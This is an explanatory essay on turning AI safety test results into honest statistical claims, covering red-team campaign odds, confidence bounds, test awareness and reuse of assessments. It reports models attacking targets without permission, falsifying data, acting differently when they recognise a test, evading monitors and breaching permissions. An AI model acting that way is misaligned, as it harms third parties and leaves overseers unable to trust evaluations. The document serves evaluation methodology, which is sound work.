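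$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}$$

In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is risky by a factor of nine. For a rate of one in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, five failures in a row reduce the odds by less than one failure does in the first case. A campaign can have a high success rate, but if it breaks risky and acceptable models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety.

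Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the model's previous reply. Counting the prompts as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The weak point is $q_1$, because measuring it requires a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour, and Kaur notes that developers almost never publish the result. A few controls also give only a rough estimate. If a team succeeds against nine out of ten control models, the 95 per cent interval for $q_1$ runs from 0.55 to nearly 1. A failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine if $q_1$ is 0.9, but only by a factor of two if it is 0.55.

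### What one hit proves

The calculations so far concern how often a behaviour occurs, not whether the system can produce it at all. One confirmed output proves that the measured system can produce the behaviour, but no number of samples without it proves that the system cannot, because a behaviour with a very small probability may also be absent from the samples.

A hit has to be a real instance of the behaviour. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would get around a blocked action, the software flagged one attempt in one of the settings, and a person who read it judged it a false alarm. Repeating the test helps rule out errors in the set-up, but a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 may not recur for a very long time. In that case, a complete log that lets someone else check the output is more useful than a second hit.

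In a recent hacking test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to take over the research systems of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. From 12 successes in 12 runs, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this set-up is above about 78 per cent.

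The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if it also had 12 attempts, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. AISI also described its results as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. More computing power or better supporting software might have helped any of the models.

The successes are proof only of what was possible in the system AISI ran. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,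 told organisations that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network.

### The supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models attack targets without permission. AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation that appeared to include internet access. Some models responded with a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

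The article should give the number of runs behind these percentages, but it does not. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, or 140 and 30 attacks in 480 runs each. With 48 runs each, the 95 per cent intervals would be 17 to 44 per cent for Astra and 1 to 17 per cent for Sol. With 480, they would be 25 to 33 per cent and 4 to 9 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives different figures for AISI's test. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Neither publication explains the difference between 29.2 and 12 per cent. They may count different acts or use different instructions, so their figures should not be combined.

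The evidence supports only the claim that, in this simulation and without its classifiers, GPT-6 Astra can carry out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody asked for, and that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not give the rate for ordinary users, who have the classifiers on and mostly ask for other things. It also does not give the rate on the real internet, because Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated.

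That result also does not show that Astra is more dangerous in general. OpenAI ran another test in which a model working on very hard hacking problems could cheat by attacking a planted target outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Both tests concern attacks beyond a model's permitted scope, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. A claim that a model is safer than its predecessor therefore means little unless it names the test.

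Similar behaviour has happened outside simulations, in other models. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with live internet access, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the permitted targets but did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet. The rate of 10 in 122 is for that mixture of models and instructions, and the rate for any single model could be different.

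### Models that recognise a test

More samples don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let $s$ be the share of test runs that the model recognises, $b$ its rate of the behaviour in those runs, and $a$ its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test then measures

$$s\,b+(1-s)\,a$$

If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, $b=0$. The measured rate is then half the true rate if the model recognises the test in half the runs, and a hundredth of the true rate if it does so in 99 per cent of runs. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

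Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for Astra's rate is narrow, at 0.10 to 0.27 per cent. But in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

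Testers can recalculate the misbehaviour rate using only the runs in which the model never mentioned a test. OpenAI did this after replaying 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, the interval for this drop is about 29 to 70 per cent. The drop was 57 per cent after OpenAI left out runs in which either model mentioned a test, so such mentions do not explain the difference.

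Astra may have recognised the test without saying so, and this could still have affected its behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models can, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to. If Astra doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it was unaware of the test than it would be for an earlier model.

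Awareness can also raise a measured rate. A model that believes its targets are fake may attack them more freely. If so, AISI's simulation would overstate Astra's real-world rate, though AISI could not yet say how much this mattered. OpenAI adds that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of scope, so the belief does not make the behaviour harmless.

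### Other prompts, tools and permissions

A test that finds no harmful responses does not limit how high the harm rate could be on a different kind of prompt. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. The test sets therefore differ from ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

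The gap is wider when the test consists of questions but the product takes actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. In one example, a tester tells a model that its developer is about to replace it and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to piece together the same facts from emails, chat messages and files, most of them unrelated, and it could run code instead of picking an answer. The inputs, the possible actions, the feedback from the environment and the processing between input and action all differ. They call their evidence preliminary and treat the issue as open, so the tester should limit a claim from such a test to the answers the model gave.

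Small changes to an agent can matter as much as a different model. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4 per cent when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. For Astra, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, while data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. A tester who had measured the policy's effect on only one model and one fault would have predicted the other results badly.

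Longer use can change the rate as well. OpenAI's dots are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between a user's requests. When OpenAI placed five other tasks between the first and last task in a test, 8.6 per cent of samples contained a moderate breach of the agent's permissions, and this rose to 19.7 per cent with ten tasks in between.

### Letting one model's assessment stand for another's

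Developers still reuse assessments, and some rules allow it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, is voluntary. It lets developers skip some assessment work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, for a "similarly safe or safer model". Broadly, a new model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, and if the developer knows of no difference between the two that would materially raise the risk.

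OpenAI reasons similarly in its system card. It did not run its tests for Critical biological capability, the highest level in its framework, on the smaller model GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the level below, and Sol had stayed below the thresholds on all four Critical tests. For dots, OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings for dangerous capabilities but ran new tests of behaviour. Apollo had tested a near-final version of Astra, which OpenAI describes as representative of the released version.

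There are good reasons to base some safety claims on tests of another version of the model. Developers release many variants, and fully assessing each would take testers away from the models most likely to be dangerous. Outside testers often have to start before training ends for their findings to affect the release. If fixing a known fault triggered months of testing, developers would have a reason to postpone the fix.

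Cost is a weaker reason to reuse an old result when the test already exists. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so another dozen runs would cost around $2,000. That is a reason to run the test on the new model. Reusing the old result makes more sense for work that is expensive to repeat, such as months of attacks by human experts.

Models' rankings also change from one test to another. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of Astra, scored far below it on most of the hacking tests but slightly above it on two of the four Critical biology tests. Luna's lower scores on easier biology tests therefore make a high score on the Critical ones unlikely but do not rule it out. Lower capability is even weaker evidence about how a model will behave. In a test with a message board full of improper instructions, Astra followed none of them, while the less capable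 GPT-6 Sol followed such instructions in 11 per cent of the samples in which it found the board.

Comparing each new version of a model only with the one before can hide a large change. If each may be 5 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth new version may be 63 per cent riskier than the fully tested one. Developers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version. They should also label the result as an inference, so that readers do not mistake it for a measurement.

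### A template for the claim

A usable claim names everything that could change the number. The entries below are for the invented office assistant that guards a door code.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Weights of 1 March, current system prompt, calendar tool on, output filter off |
| Behaviour | The reply contains the door code, in digits or words |
| Prompts | 3,000 messages drawn independently from February's visitors, with no deliberate attacks |
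| Decoding | Plain sampling at temperature 1, up to 500 tokens |
| Judge | A program that searches for the code and caught all 200 leaks that testers planted |
| Samples | One reply per prompt, 0 leaks in 3,000 |
| Bound | At most 0.1 per cent of replies, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Not tested | Attackers, conversations of several turns, whether the model recognised the test |
| Expiry | 1 June, or any change to the system, decoding rule or type of visitor |

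We can state the claim as "With this set-up, and for messages like those of February's visitors, we are 95 per cent confident that the assistant gives away the code in at most one in 1,000 replies." If some evidence comes from another model, the table needs another row with that model's name and the reason its result should apply.

The developer should also decide in advance which events would end the claim early. If 10,000 visitors write each month, the bound allows for ten leaks a month on average. At that rate, less than 5 per cent of months would have sixteen or more leaks, so the developer could withdraw the claim and test again once a month's count reaches sixteen.

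Few developers publish enough to fill in such a table. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Three overstated claims, rewritten

The overstated versions below are invented, but the data behind them are real.

The 16,600 malicious emails that Dots blocked came in 100 runs of 166 attacks each. Because the independent trials are the runs rather than the emails, the results don't support the claim that fewer than one in 5,000 emails will get through. They do support a narrower claim: "In 100 simulated runs, each with 166 attack emails written by OpenAI's attacker model, no attack succeeded. We are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such runs would contain a successful attack."

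The data support this claim: "In AISI's simulation of difficult cybersecurity challenges, with the cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The test does not measure the rate in ordinary use or on the real internet." They do not support the claim "GPT-6 Astra launches supply-chain attacks 29 per cent of the time."

The claim "GPT-6 Luna does not have Critical biological capability" omits that OpenAI inferred this from another model's results. An accurate version would read: "OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna. It expects Luna to fall below the thresholds because GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Luna scored lower than Sol on all of the easier biology tests."
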